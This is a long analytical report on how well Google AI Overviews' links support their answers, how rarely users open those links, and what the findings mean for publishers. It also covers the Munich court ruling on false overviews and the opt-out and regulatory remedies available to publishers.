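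However, the leaked instructions in RESONEO's report direct Gemini to "never use your internal knowledge" when answering. Google also repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship within a day of his publishing it in a blog post, so the claim must have come from that post. Retrieved pages clearly shape Google's answers, at least when the model has no answer from its training.

### Why the links may have got worse under Gemini 3

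Among Oumi's paired questions, the share of correct overviews that were ungrounded rose by about 18 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly, if at all. More reliance on memory would explain both trends. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, up from 55.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a large improvement in answering such questions without sources. The larger Qwen models also generally relied on memory more often than the smaller ones. But Search was probably running Flash rather than Pro, and nobody has tested whether Flash relied on memory more often than its predecessor did.

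Training for reasoning could also contribute. Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it in this way. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly less faithful. This training could therefore make overviews more accurate without improving their links, but a rise in unsupported correct answers as large as the one Oumi found would need another cause.

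According to Google's 2025 paper, the custom training for AI Mode rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. That training should make correct answers with unsupportive links less common, but Google doesn't mention the same training for AI Overviews in the paper.

Longer answers are a simpler explanation. In the paired set, the share of correct overviews with full support fell from 58 to 40 per cent. For length alone to produce this fall, with claims again failing independently, the number of claims would have to grow by a factor of

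ln(0.40) / ln(0.58) ≈ 1.7.

An average of three claims in February would imply about 1.8 in October. That increase is possible, especially if Gemini 3 added more background to short factual answers. Oumi could check this by comparing the lengths of the overviews in the two rounds. If the lengths were about the same, the highlighted passages must have become less likely to support each claim.

That could happen even if the model used its sources as carefully as before. Google might have highlighted shorter passages, shown fewer of the pages the model used, or changed how it ranks supporting links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) quotes Hema Budaraju, a Google vice-president, on the company's continuing work on "how we show and rank links". The changes she announced came in May, too late to affect Oumi's results, but Google may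 have made others between October and February.

Google's instructions to the model may also have changed. When Abbas and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt from zero to four, the share of answers it gave from memory rose from 5.4 to 12.6 per cent. Giving the model ten passages instead of one made no clear difference. A new prompt introduced with Gemini 3 could therefore have affected how well the links supported the answers, even if the two models were equally good at using sources.

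## What users do with citations, and what checking them can tell

Few people who see an AI Overview open its links, so most never find out whether the links support the text. The links may still affect how much readers trust the text.

### How often people open the links

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software for the Pew Research Center. In March 2025, these people made 91,121 visits to Google Search pages, and about 18 per cent of their searches produced an overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 per cent of visits to such pages, or roughly 160 times that month.

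They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had an overview, in 8 per cent of visits compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session, which meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

The 1 per cent figure is probably too low. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three links, which were all that a desktop page then showed without a further click. They also never saw the participants' overviews, so they collected the results pages again on 10 and 11 April and compared the participants' clicks with the links that appeared then. The average overlap measured by Xu and colleagues suggests that only about 27 per cent of an overview's links would still be there on a later date. If that applied to Pew's data,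 the true click rate would be nearly 4 per cent. Links for trending searches probably change faster than most, so this correction is probably too large.

Google disputed Pew's findings when they came out in July 2025, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The comparison is difficult because overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, which people may treat differently even without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the query and for each person's habits, and the differences remained. When the query was not a question, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high with an overview as without one, and the odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high. For questions, the increase in the odds of ending the session was much smaller.

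### The field experiment

Even with such adjustments, browsing data can't show that overviews cause people to click less. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether they do by hiding overviews from some users at random. They recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website for research participants. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed an extension that recorded their searches, clicks and scrolling. The extension first checked the previous 20 days of browsing history, to exclude people who rarely searched and people who used their computers mainly for surveys.

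The 1,065 people who passed each took part for two weeks. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview to someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42 per cent of them triggered an overview.

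| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites, not counting advertisements, by 38 per cent and increased searches without such a click by a third. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the extension changed nothing but the overviews. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper, based on 68,089 searches, puts the two effects at 39.8 and 34.5 per cent.

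More than 80 per cent of overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these accounted for almost all of the effect. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. But Google decides where to put each overview, so the two positions may have involved different kinds of search. In the revised paper, the effect was clear for searches for information but not for searches to reach a particular website or buy something.

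The experiment also gives a second estimate of how often people open the cited sources. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen write that links inside overviews received about 8 per cent of all clicks, but they don't specify which clicks they counted. If they counted clicks to outside sites only after searches with an overview, people opened about three cited links per hundred such searches. If they counted clicks to outside sites after all searches, people opened about ten per hundred searches with an overview. Both figures are higher than Pew's, but people would still leave most overviews unchecked.

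Overviews account for only some of the searches that end without a click. Of every hundred searches with an overview, 72 ended without a visit to an outside website, but 54 would have done so without one. A search without a click can also be a success, since someone who wants to know when a museum opens may need only one line of text. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls this "good abandonment" and gives an example in which a new ranking model increased clicks while the estimated number of satisfied users who didn't click fell.

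People who lost overviews were no less satisfied than those who kept them, which suggests that overviews hadn't saved them a lot of trouble. In a survey after the two weeks, both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. More than 95 per cent of each group had noticed no change or were unsure.

These scores measure how good the information seemed to participants, so they don't show that the overviews were accurate or well supported. A participant who read a wrong date and never checked it would have had no reason to rate Google lower. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether either group found more correct answers.

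The AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. It also rated Google much lower, at about 3 out of 5. Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

### Whether citations raise trust

Two large experiments have tested whether citations make people trust an AI answer more, and whether it matters what is cited. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. For part of the group, the citations were relevant pages that the researchers' software had found by searching Google for the text of the answer. For the rest, they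 were web addresses taken from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. These gains are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13.

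A gap of 0.13 points is weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations increase trust. With about 870 ratings in the random group and over a thousand in the group without citations, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The statistical tests also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than they look.

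*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used a larger sample of 4,927 people, representative of US adults, and real text from AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the text with references and others saw it without. Some of the references were accurate, and others were broken, invalid or made up. References significantly increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and the increase was the same whether or not the references were valid. When the topics were analysed separately, though, the increase in trust was statistically significant for only three: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police.

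Bad citations removed most of the gain in trust in the first experiment but none of it in the second. This may be because Ding and colleagues' random addresses often had nothing to do with the question, which a user could see by moving the mouse over the citation number.

Neither experiment tested the kind of link that Oumi found. The pages that an ungrounded overview cites are usually about the right subject but lack one of the facts in the answer. Readers can't see this without reading the page, so such a link probably raises trust about as much as a good one. The "valid" citations in the first experiment were found by searching for the finished answer, and nobody checked that they supported it.

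A smaller study, *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), found that showing sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for technical questions and factual ones like those in SimpleQA.

### What happens when people check

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so presumably fewer would have read the page. About 42 per cent of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

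People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Checking may reduce trust, or people may check answers they already doubt, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Answers with random citations that participants had checked scored 7.55 for trust, about the same as answers with no citations. But people who had found an irrelevant citation did not trust the next few answers any less. They seem to have treated it as a fault in one answer rather than a reason to doubt the system.

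Interviews and observation suggest a similar pattern. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

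The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI more check it less. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants with more trust clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, people who trusted AI-generated information at the start made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than those who didn't. The second result comes from people's own searches over two weeks, so it is probably closer to normal behaviour.

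Some researchers worry about a broader loss of independent judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer in place of their own thinking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes one form of this, in which people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. But the researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong and did not measure whether people checked the advice. With a system that is right nine times in ten, accepting an answer without checking is often reasonable, so the result may not apply to AI Overviews.

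### What a missing source says about the answer

Oumi's February results allow a rough estimate of how much more likely an answer is to be wrong when a user checks a claim in the overview and finds no support for it. In Webb's figures, about 68.5 per cent of claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about half in incorrect overviews. Incorrect overviews contained only 8 per cent of all claims.

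Before any check, the chance that an overview is correct is 1,472 in 1,609, or 91.5 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance after a check of one randomly chosen claim:

If the claim is supported: (0.915 × 0.685) / (0.915 × 0.685 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

If it is unsupported: (0.915 × 0.315) / (0.915 × 0.315 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87.

Finding one unsupported claim therefore lowers the chance that the answer is right by only four or five percentage points, because unsupported claims are common in correct overviews too. Of every 33 unsupported claims, 29 came from overviews that answered correctly.

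An answer's likelihood of being correct before its citations are checked matters more than the check. The following table uses the same shares of supported claims for easier and harder questions, although the shares might well differ between the two.

| Chance that the answer is right before the check | After one supported claim | After one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (a harder question) | 76% | 60% |
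| 91.5% (Oumi's February test) | 94% | 87% |
| 98% (an easier question) | 99% | 97% |

Webb's percentages are rounded, which matters most for the small group of claims in incorrect overviews. The supported share of those claims could be from about 44 to 56 per cent, which puts the chance that an unsupported claim comes from a correct overview between 86 and 89 per cent.

Checking more claims gives more evidence, but it is hard to know how much. If three claims in an overview all lacked support, and each failure were independent evidence, the chance that the answer is right would fall to about 73 per cent. But unsupported claims tend to occur together, so the second and third failures add less than the first.

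Mistakes by HallOumi++, Oumi's judge model, could make correct and incorrect overviews look more alike, and so make missing support look less informative than it is. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the rates that the Northwestern researchers found for the older HallOumi, about 89 per cent of claims in correct overviews and 61 per cent in incorrect ones would actually have been supported. An unsupported claim would then lower the chance that the answer is right to about 76 per cent. Those error rates are probably too high for HallOumi++, but a person who reads carefully may still learn somewhat more from missing support than the 87 per cent figure would indicate.

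The calculation also treats all claims alike, but a user would normally check the claim that answers the question. Webb doesn't report support for that claim separately, so the effect of checking it is unknown.

The calculation also does not distinguish cited pages that are silent on the answer from those that contradict it, though a contradiction should count far more against the answer. For illustration, if a cited page contradicted the answer in 2 per cent of correct overviews and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, finding a contradiction would reduce the chance that the answer is right from 91.5 to about 52 per cent.

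Users sometimes see a contradiction without opening any links. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. According to the Miami Herald text, a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared directly below the overview.

When the linked pages neither support nor contradict the answer, however, it is still probably right. The user has lost the time spent reading them and the reason the link seemed to provide for believing the answer.

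### Answers that users can't check from the links

Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, considers this loss serious. "How can you check?" he asked in the Times article. On this view, a correct answer is little more useful than a guess if its links don't help the reader check it.

One reply is that users can look elsewhere. In the same article, Pratik Verma, chief executive of the AI company Okahu, advises people never to trust a single source and always to compare it with another. Even an unsupported answer makes this easier, because it gives users a specific claim to search for. Someone who has read that the invented Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1891 can search for that year and the town's name, and may quickly find a local history page that settles the matter.

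Checking an overview by searching again works for people who do it, and Agarwal and Sen's data give some indication of how many do. Users who check this way should make more searches when overviews are present. The control group, which saw overviews, made about five more searches per person over the two weeks than the group without them, on an average of 98. But the margin of error runs from about 12 fewer to 22 more, so there may have been no extra searches.

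A second search is also not always an independent check. A query that includes the answer tends to bring up pages that repeat it, and Seymour and colleagues saw people return to the AI's own sources. Repeating the original question may produce another overview. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety assessment by an American non-profit for children and families, repeated identical history questions in AI Overviews and AI Mode and found that 43 per cent of the responses differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. A user who gets different years from two overviews knows to look further, but two overviews that agree may contain the same mistake from the same model.

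Koukoumidis is right that when a link doesn't support an answer, users lose the quickest way to confirm it and much of the time the overview was meant to save. But an unconfirmed answer can still be useful if it comes from a system with a good record. A nine-in-ten chance of being right is enough to settle a bet about a lighthouse but not to decide a medicine dose.

### How to check an overview

Readers can save time by checking only the claim that matters to them. Xu and colleagues found support for 89 per cent of claims when they used the full text of all the cited pages, so a reader who looks beyond the first link will usually be able to confirm a single claim. Confirming a whole overview takes much longer and fails more often than not.

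The best place to start is the link nearest the claim. If the highlighted passage doesn't contain the fact, readers can use the browser's search function to look for a name or year elsewhere on the page. They should also check that the page is about the same event, person and year, unlike the pages cited in the Oscars example.

If the cited page doesn't address the claim, the reader can quickly check the other links. After that, searching for a better source, such as the newspaper report in the Bob Marley case, is usually faster than reading further. If a page contradicts the overview, the reader should not rely on the answer until a source close to the event settles the question. Two websites that agree count as one source if one copied the other or both copied the same encyclopedia entry.

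Common Sense Media argues that a link in an overview means only that the system consulted the page, whereas a researcher's citation means that the page supports the statement. The model may not even have used the page when writing, because Google's own description allows for links that are found after the text is written. Common Sense Media wants Google to replace the footnote-style links with a design that doesn't imply support for each claim, and to label social media posts and forums so that users can tell them from official or academic sources. Of the more than 2,100 citations it examined, 29 per cent led to such user-generated content, shown in the same format as other sources.

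### New ways of displaying sources

In late 2026, Google was testing changes to the links that could make checking harder. On 11 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* that one test put the source icons and the number of cited sites below the overview instead of above it. Users see the full list when they hover over them. Schwartz expects fewer clicks as a result, which is plausible because a user who finds the answer in the first line may never reach the bottom, but no published data show the effect. The May 2026 update, by contrast, put more links within the text.

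The other change is that users may now see a short AI-written description of a source before they open it. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions*, reported on 23 October that these descriptions can appear on the cards that list an overview's sources. Schwartz saw them for some searches but not others. Brodie Clark, the search consultant who first noticed them, said that the text does not appear in that form on the cited page and seems to summarise whatever Google considers most relevant to the search.

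A good description could save the user a click by showing that a page covers the wrong year. But the description is also written by AI and may not match the page. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a similar aid with people judging whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly from documents. Some worked with the full source text, some with retrieved passages and some with explanations written by an AI model. The explanations made checking quick but led people to trust the tool too much and miss more of its errors.

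Source descriptions in overviews could have the same effect. If the card for Port Ellery's tourist office described the page as covering the lighthouse's history since 1891, few users would open it and find no dates.

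## What the finding means for the publishers whose pages are cited

Overviews can affect publishers in three ways. An overview may cite a page for something the page doesn't state, which is misattribution. It may leave out the page that does contain the fact. And readers may take the answer from the overview without opening any page, however good the links are. The table shows all three for the invented Port Ellery lighthouse, assuming that a local newspaper article gives the opening year.

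| Effect | At Port Ellery | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | The overview links the year 1891 to the tourist office's page, which has no dates | A check of each statement against its own link |
| Missing credit | The newspaper article gives the year but gets no link | A comparison of the links with the pages Gemini read |
| No visit | The reader takes the year from the overview and opens neither page | Traffic data and experiments |

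Oumi's result is mainly about misattribution. It is only indirectly relevant to whether publishers go uncredited, because a claim that the links don't support could have come from the model's training rather than from an unlinked page. Oumi did not measure traffic, income or reputation, so its analysis is not evidence that any publisher was harmed.

### Misattribution

Oumi's figure is a rough measure even of misattribution. HallOumi++ seems to have judged an overview's passages together, so a fact from the newspaper could pass even if the link beside it went to the tourist office. A claim with no link next to it could also fail, even though it wasn't credited to any particular page. The Northwestern study of health questions is a closer measure because it checked statements against their own links. Its corrected estimate was that about 43 per cent of linked statements lacked support.

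Misattribution is most likely to damage a publisher's reputation when the statement is false, but neither study separates false statements from true ones. The nearest figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who found 2,609 claims that a cited page contradicted, about one for every three overviews. A reader who trusts such an overview will assume the page supports a statement it contradicts. The overview about Yo-Yo Ma cited the Classical Music Hall of Fame in this way.

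Most documented cases involving news, such as the links to copied articles that Columbia's researchers found, come from AI products other than AI Overviews.

In the best-known failure involving a recipe, in May 2024, an overview suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. PPC Land traces the advice to an old forum post. This was a different kind of error, because the post contained the advice and a link to it would have passed a check like Oumi's.

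### Missing credit

Nobody outside Google can count the pages that should have been linked but weren't, because that requires knowing which pages Gemini processed. The most direct evidence still comes from RESONEO, which found pages in the code behind overviews that were missing from the visible links.

Xu and colleagues compared the links in overviews with the ordinary results below them. On average, 29.8 per cent of the domains an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. Only 31.5 per cent were among the top five results, and 48.0 per cent were among the top ten.

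The 29.8 per cent shows that Google chooses links for overviews differently from the way it ranks results. It does not measure missing credit, because it does not show that any page in the results supplied a fact without getting a link. The websites concerned benefit, since they get a link on a page where they would otherwise not appear. Overviews also spread their links more widely than the ordinary results do. The ten most-cited websites received 29.7 per cent of overview links, while the ten most common websites in the ordinary results had 54.5 per cent of the places.

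The cited websites from outside the first page were at least as high in quality as those that also appeared in the results. They scored an average of 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.724 for the other group. Only 3.4 per cent of the links to them led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 18.5 per cent for the other group.

Publishers lose from this selection when their pages rank near the top of the results but get no link in the overview, which usually sits above them. The overlap figures give the share of cited domains that rank highly, so they don't show how many high-ranking publishers go uncited.

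### Lost visits

The third effect doesn't depend on whether the links support the text, and it probably takes the most visits away from publishers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 23 per hundred searches that triggered one. Estimates of how often people open a cited link range from about one to ten per hundred overviews. If Google replaced every unsupportive link with one that supports the text, it would redistribute some of those few visits among publishers, but it would not bring back the 23 lost clicks unless better links also made people click more.

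Whether a lost visit costs a publisher money depends on how the page makes money. Xu and colleagues compared the embedded frames on the cited pages with EasyList, a public list of advertising code, and found display advertising on 30,994 of the 61,212 pages, or 50.6 per cent. That is a minimum, because it counts the social media pages they did not read as having no advertising. Without those 8,688 links, the share is 59 per cent.

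The share was highest for hobbies and leisure (63 per cent) and sport (60 per cent), and much lower for health (28 per cent). Publishers in fields with a low share may still be at risk, because many of them rely on subscriptions or sales, which also require people to visit the site.

Xu and colleagues argue that Google keeps its own advertising income while publishers lose theirs, but their data on this are limited. Google's sponsored results appeared on only 164 of the 7,583 pages with an overview, and above the overview on 39 of them. The sample consisted of trending searches, which are seldom about buying something, so a sample of shopping searches would probably show far more. Google also sells advertisements inside overviews in twelve countries, according to PPC Land. The advertising-data firm Adthena examined 25,000 results pages in November 2025 and found such advertisements on 13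 of them, or 0.052 per cent.

#### Traffic figures

Wikipedia shows that a website can get many links and still lose readers. It was the second most-cited website in the Washington University audit, after YouTube, with 4.4 per cent of all links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimate that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 per cent. Their study is quasi-experimental, meaning it relies on differences in exposure that the researchers did not create. That makes it weaker evidence than a randomised experiment but stronger than a publisher's own before-and-after figures. Wikipedia does not sell advertising, but it needs readers who may become editors or donors.

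The figures from publishers and the advertising industry, which Xu and colleagues and PPC Land have collected, vary enormously.

| Source of the figures | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Digital Content Next, survey of premium publishers, mid-2025 | Median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks, compared with a year earlier |
| Index Exchange, data from 1,200 publishers | Opportunities to show advertisements down 40–50% in health and nutrition, about 7% in news |
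| Blood Cancer UK, a charity, August 2026 | 53% fewer views of its page on leukaemia |
| Stereogum, a music publication | Loss of 70% of advertising revenue |
| The Planet D, a travel blog | 90% less traffic, after which it closed |

None of these figures isolates the effect of overviews. The Digital Content Next survey is more than a year old and covers all visits from Google Search. Some publishers in it reported growth, though twice as many reported declines. The last two rows are individual cases that became known because the losses were severe. But the contrast between health and news fits the Washington University data, in which overviews appeared for 27 per cent of health queries and 7.5 per cent of political ones.

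Studies of click-through rates, the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click, also differ on the trend. The search-data company Ahrefs compared searches with and without overviews, according to PPC Land. The top result's click-through rate was 34.5 per cent lower with an overview in its April 2025 analysis and 58 per cent lower in its February 2026 follow-up.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reports a partial recovery over roughly the same period. The click-through rate for ordinary results on pages with an overview rose from 1.3 per cent in December 2025 to 2.4 per cent in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Seer's new chart shows a rate of 1.8 per cent for July 2025, whereas an earlier figure for that month was 0.57 per cent. The recovery may therefore partly reflect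 a change in Seer's data.

Xu and colleagues warn that lost traffic could eventually make overviews worse. Publishers would produce less material of good quality, Google would rely more on user-generated content, and more claims would lack support. The first two steps are plausible, but the researchers' audit gives little reason to expect the third, because they found hardly any relation between a source's credibility and whether it supported the claims.

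### Google's claim about better clicks

Google argues that the clicks publishers still get are worth more. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, the company says that the total volume of clicks to websites has been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that it sends slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. It defines these as clicks where the user doesn't quickly return to the results.

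The average quality of clicks could easily rise without any benefit to publishers. People who want a single date used to open a page, read the date and leave. If the overview now gives them the date, those short visits disappear and the remaining visits last longer on average. Some of the lost visits would have earned money, because a page can show an advertisement to someone who stays only a few seconds.

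For publishers to get as many quality clicks as before from searches with an overview, the share of clicks that count as quality would have to rise a great deal. If *q* is the share of quality clicks without overviews and *q′* the share with them, Agarwal and Sen's figures of 0.61 and 0.38 clicks per search require that

0.38 × *q′* ≥ 0.61 × *q*, so *q′* ≥ 1.6 × *q*.

If half of all clicks were quality clicks before, 80 per cent would have to be quality clicks now to make up for the loss in clicks. If the share was above 62 per cent before, the loss would not be made up even if every click were now a quality click.

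More searching could make up part of the difference. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has told investors that overviews increase the kinds of queries that show them by over 10 per cent, according to PPC Land. With 10 per cent more searches, outside clicks would still be about 31 per cent lower than without overviews (0.38 × 1.1 = 0.42, compared with 0.61).

This calculation doesn't disprove Google's statement about total clicks. The experiment covered American users of desktop Chrome, while Google's total covers every kind of search, and growth in clicks from other searches could offset the losses. But even if the total is stable, a publisher can still lose readers if most of them arrive through questions that overviews answer.

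Google also says it sends websites billions of clicks a week through AI search, according to Search Engine Roundtable. At five trillion searches a year, each billion clicks a week is about one click per hundred searches.

#### The new click data

Since 1 December 2026, website owners have been able to check some of this themselves. In *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, Southern (2026) reports that Google has added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Until then, the tool's AI reports showed only impressions, which count how often a site's links appeared.

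Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that most of the websites he checked did not, though he warns that they are not a fair sample of the web. AI impressions in Search rose for every site between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates fell for most.

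Other early results are mixed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in a check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes site owners' reports of rates lower than, equal to or higher than those for ordinary search.

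Google's statement is compatible with these results, since if half of the sites do better in AI features, the other half do the same or worse. None of the figures can settle the dispute over lost traffic, because a site could have a higher click-through rate in overviews and still get fewer visits than it would if overviews didn't exist. Clicks also don't show whether a page supported the statement beside its link. A publisher can see how often an overview linked to its page but would have to find the overview to learn what Google had credited to the page.

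### The Munich ruling

The Landgericht München I, a regional court in Munich, has examined an overview's links in detail. On 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop spreading false statements about two related publishing companies. News outlets reported the decision in June. The overviews were about these companies, which had not published the pages that Google cited.

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overviews appeared in January 2026 in response to searches for the bookseller Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It accused the company of luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid identification. It also linked the company to other businesses and advised readers not to pay unjustified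 demands.

None of the linked pages contained the central accusations, which connected the plaintiffs with the other business at issue and described frequent changes of name. The source listed first was a law firm's article warning about another company, and it didn't mention the plaintiffs. The law firm was thus credited with accusations it had never made.

Some of the other statements had more support. Google submitted customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service, and argued that the overviews were based entirely on other websites. The court granted most of the requests for an injunction. It prohibited eight of the ten statements that the companies had listed about the first plaintiff.

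#### The court's reasoning

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine is liable for the content of its results only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search engine can't check every page and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court decided that neither reason applies to overviews, because Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on and people can find what they need without overviews.

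The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, partly because the AI had written them in its own words and arranged them under its own headings. Its main reason was that they contained accusations missing from the search results. The victims also couldn't sue the linked websites over accusations those websites had never made, so limiting Google's liability would have left the victims without adequate protection.

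Google argued that users could check an overview through its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. It compared overviews to newspaper front pages, which can be unlawful on their own even if the article inside corrects the impression. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The research showing that people rarely open links supports the court's view of how they read overviews.

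*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the case as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The ruling is not final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal. No decision on the appeal appears to have come out by early December.

Other German courts have been more cautious. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that a Berlin court decided in early June, in a different context, that overviews are a form of search result for which Google has only limited liability. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews but dismissed the case on its facts.

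#### What it means for unsupportive links

Under the Munich court's reasoning, an unsupportive link weakens Google's defence, because it shows that the statement didn't come from someone else. But the plaintiffs won because the statements harmed them and were false or otherwise unlawful. German law generally requires people to tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones. The ruling therefore doesn't make it unlawful in itself to link to a page that doesn't support the statement, which is what Oumi counted. The court also didn't need to decide whether the law firm could object to the use of its article.

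The ruling could still lead to better links if Google responded by checking overviews against their sources more strictly, which would catch unsupported claims whether they were true or false. Google could more easily stop showing overviews for searches that combine a company's name with a word like "scam", but that would not improve the links in other overviews.

### Remedies for publishers

Most remedies available in December 2026 give publishers more control over whether Google uses their pages, but few address whether those pages support what Google writes.

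#### Reporting an error

Google's November documentation on attribution includes advice for site owners whose content it has misattributed. This is the only remedy aimed directly at misattribution, but it depends on the publisher noticing the error. Because an overview's wording and links change in almost every new version, a correction may come too late to matter, or a similar error may reappear.

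Complaints to Google can be slow, as the Munich plaintiffs found. They wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Their legal complaint concerned false statements and predated Google's new guidance, so a report of misattribution may now proceed differently.

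Google also advises publishers to check their pages for factual errors and keep them up to date, so that AI answers represent them accurately. It added this advice to its guide for site owners in December, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. The advice could help when a page is out of date or contradicts itself, like the Bob Marley Museum's Wikipedia page, which gives two opening years, but it can't help the Port Ellery tourist office, whose page is accurate but doesn't give the year that Google attributes to it.

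#### Opting out

Since the summer of 2026, a setting in Search Console has let site owners remove a whole site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's news feed. Changes take effect within a day or two. Before that, publishers could keep their text out of overviews only with controls that also affected their ordinary search listings. The new setting doesn't stop Google from training models on the site's content.

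Opting out protects a publisher from misattribution, because Google no longer links its pages in overviews. But if the Port Ellery newspaper opts out, Google can still answer the question from other pages or from the model's training. The newspaper would then lose the few visitors who might have clicked its link, and the overview would no longer link to the only page that supports the year. If many publishers of good sources did the same, the links in overviews could support the answers less often.

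A control for individual pages, due on 3 March 2027, would let a newspaper, for example, withhold its investigations but leave its opening hours and event listings available. It would still not change how Google matches the remaining pages to statements.

#### The UK requirement

Google is introducing these controls under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA has designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to impose specific rules on the company. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed rules on how Google treats publishers, summarised in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and explain clearly how it uses that content.

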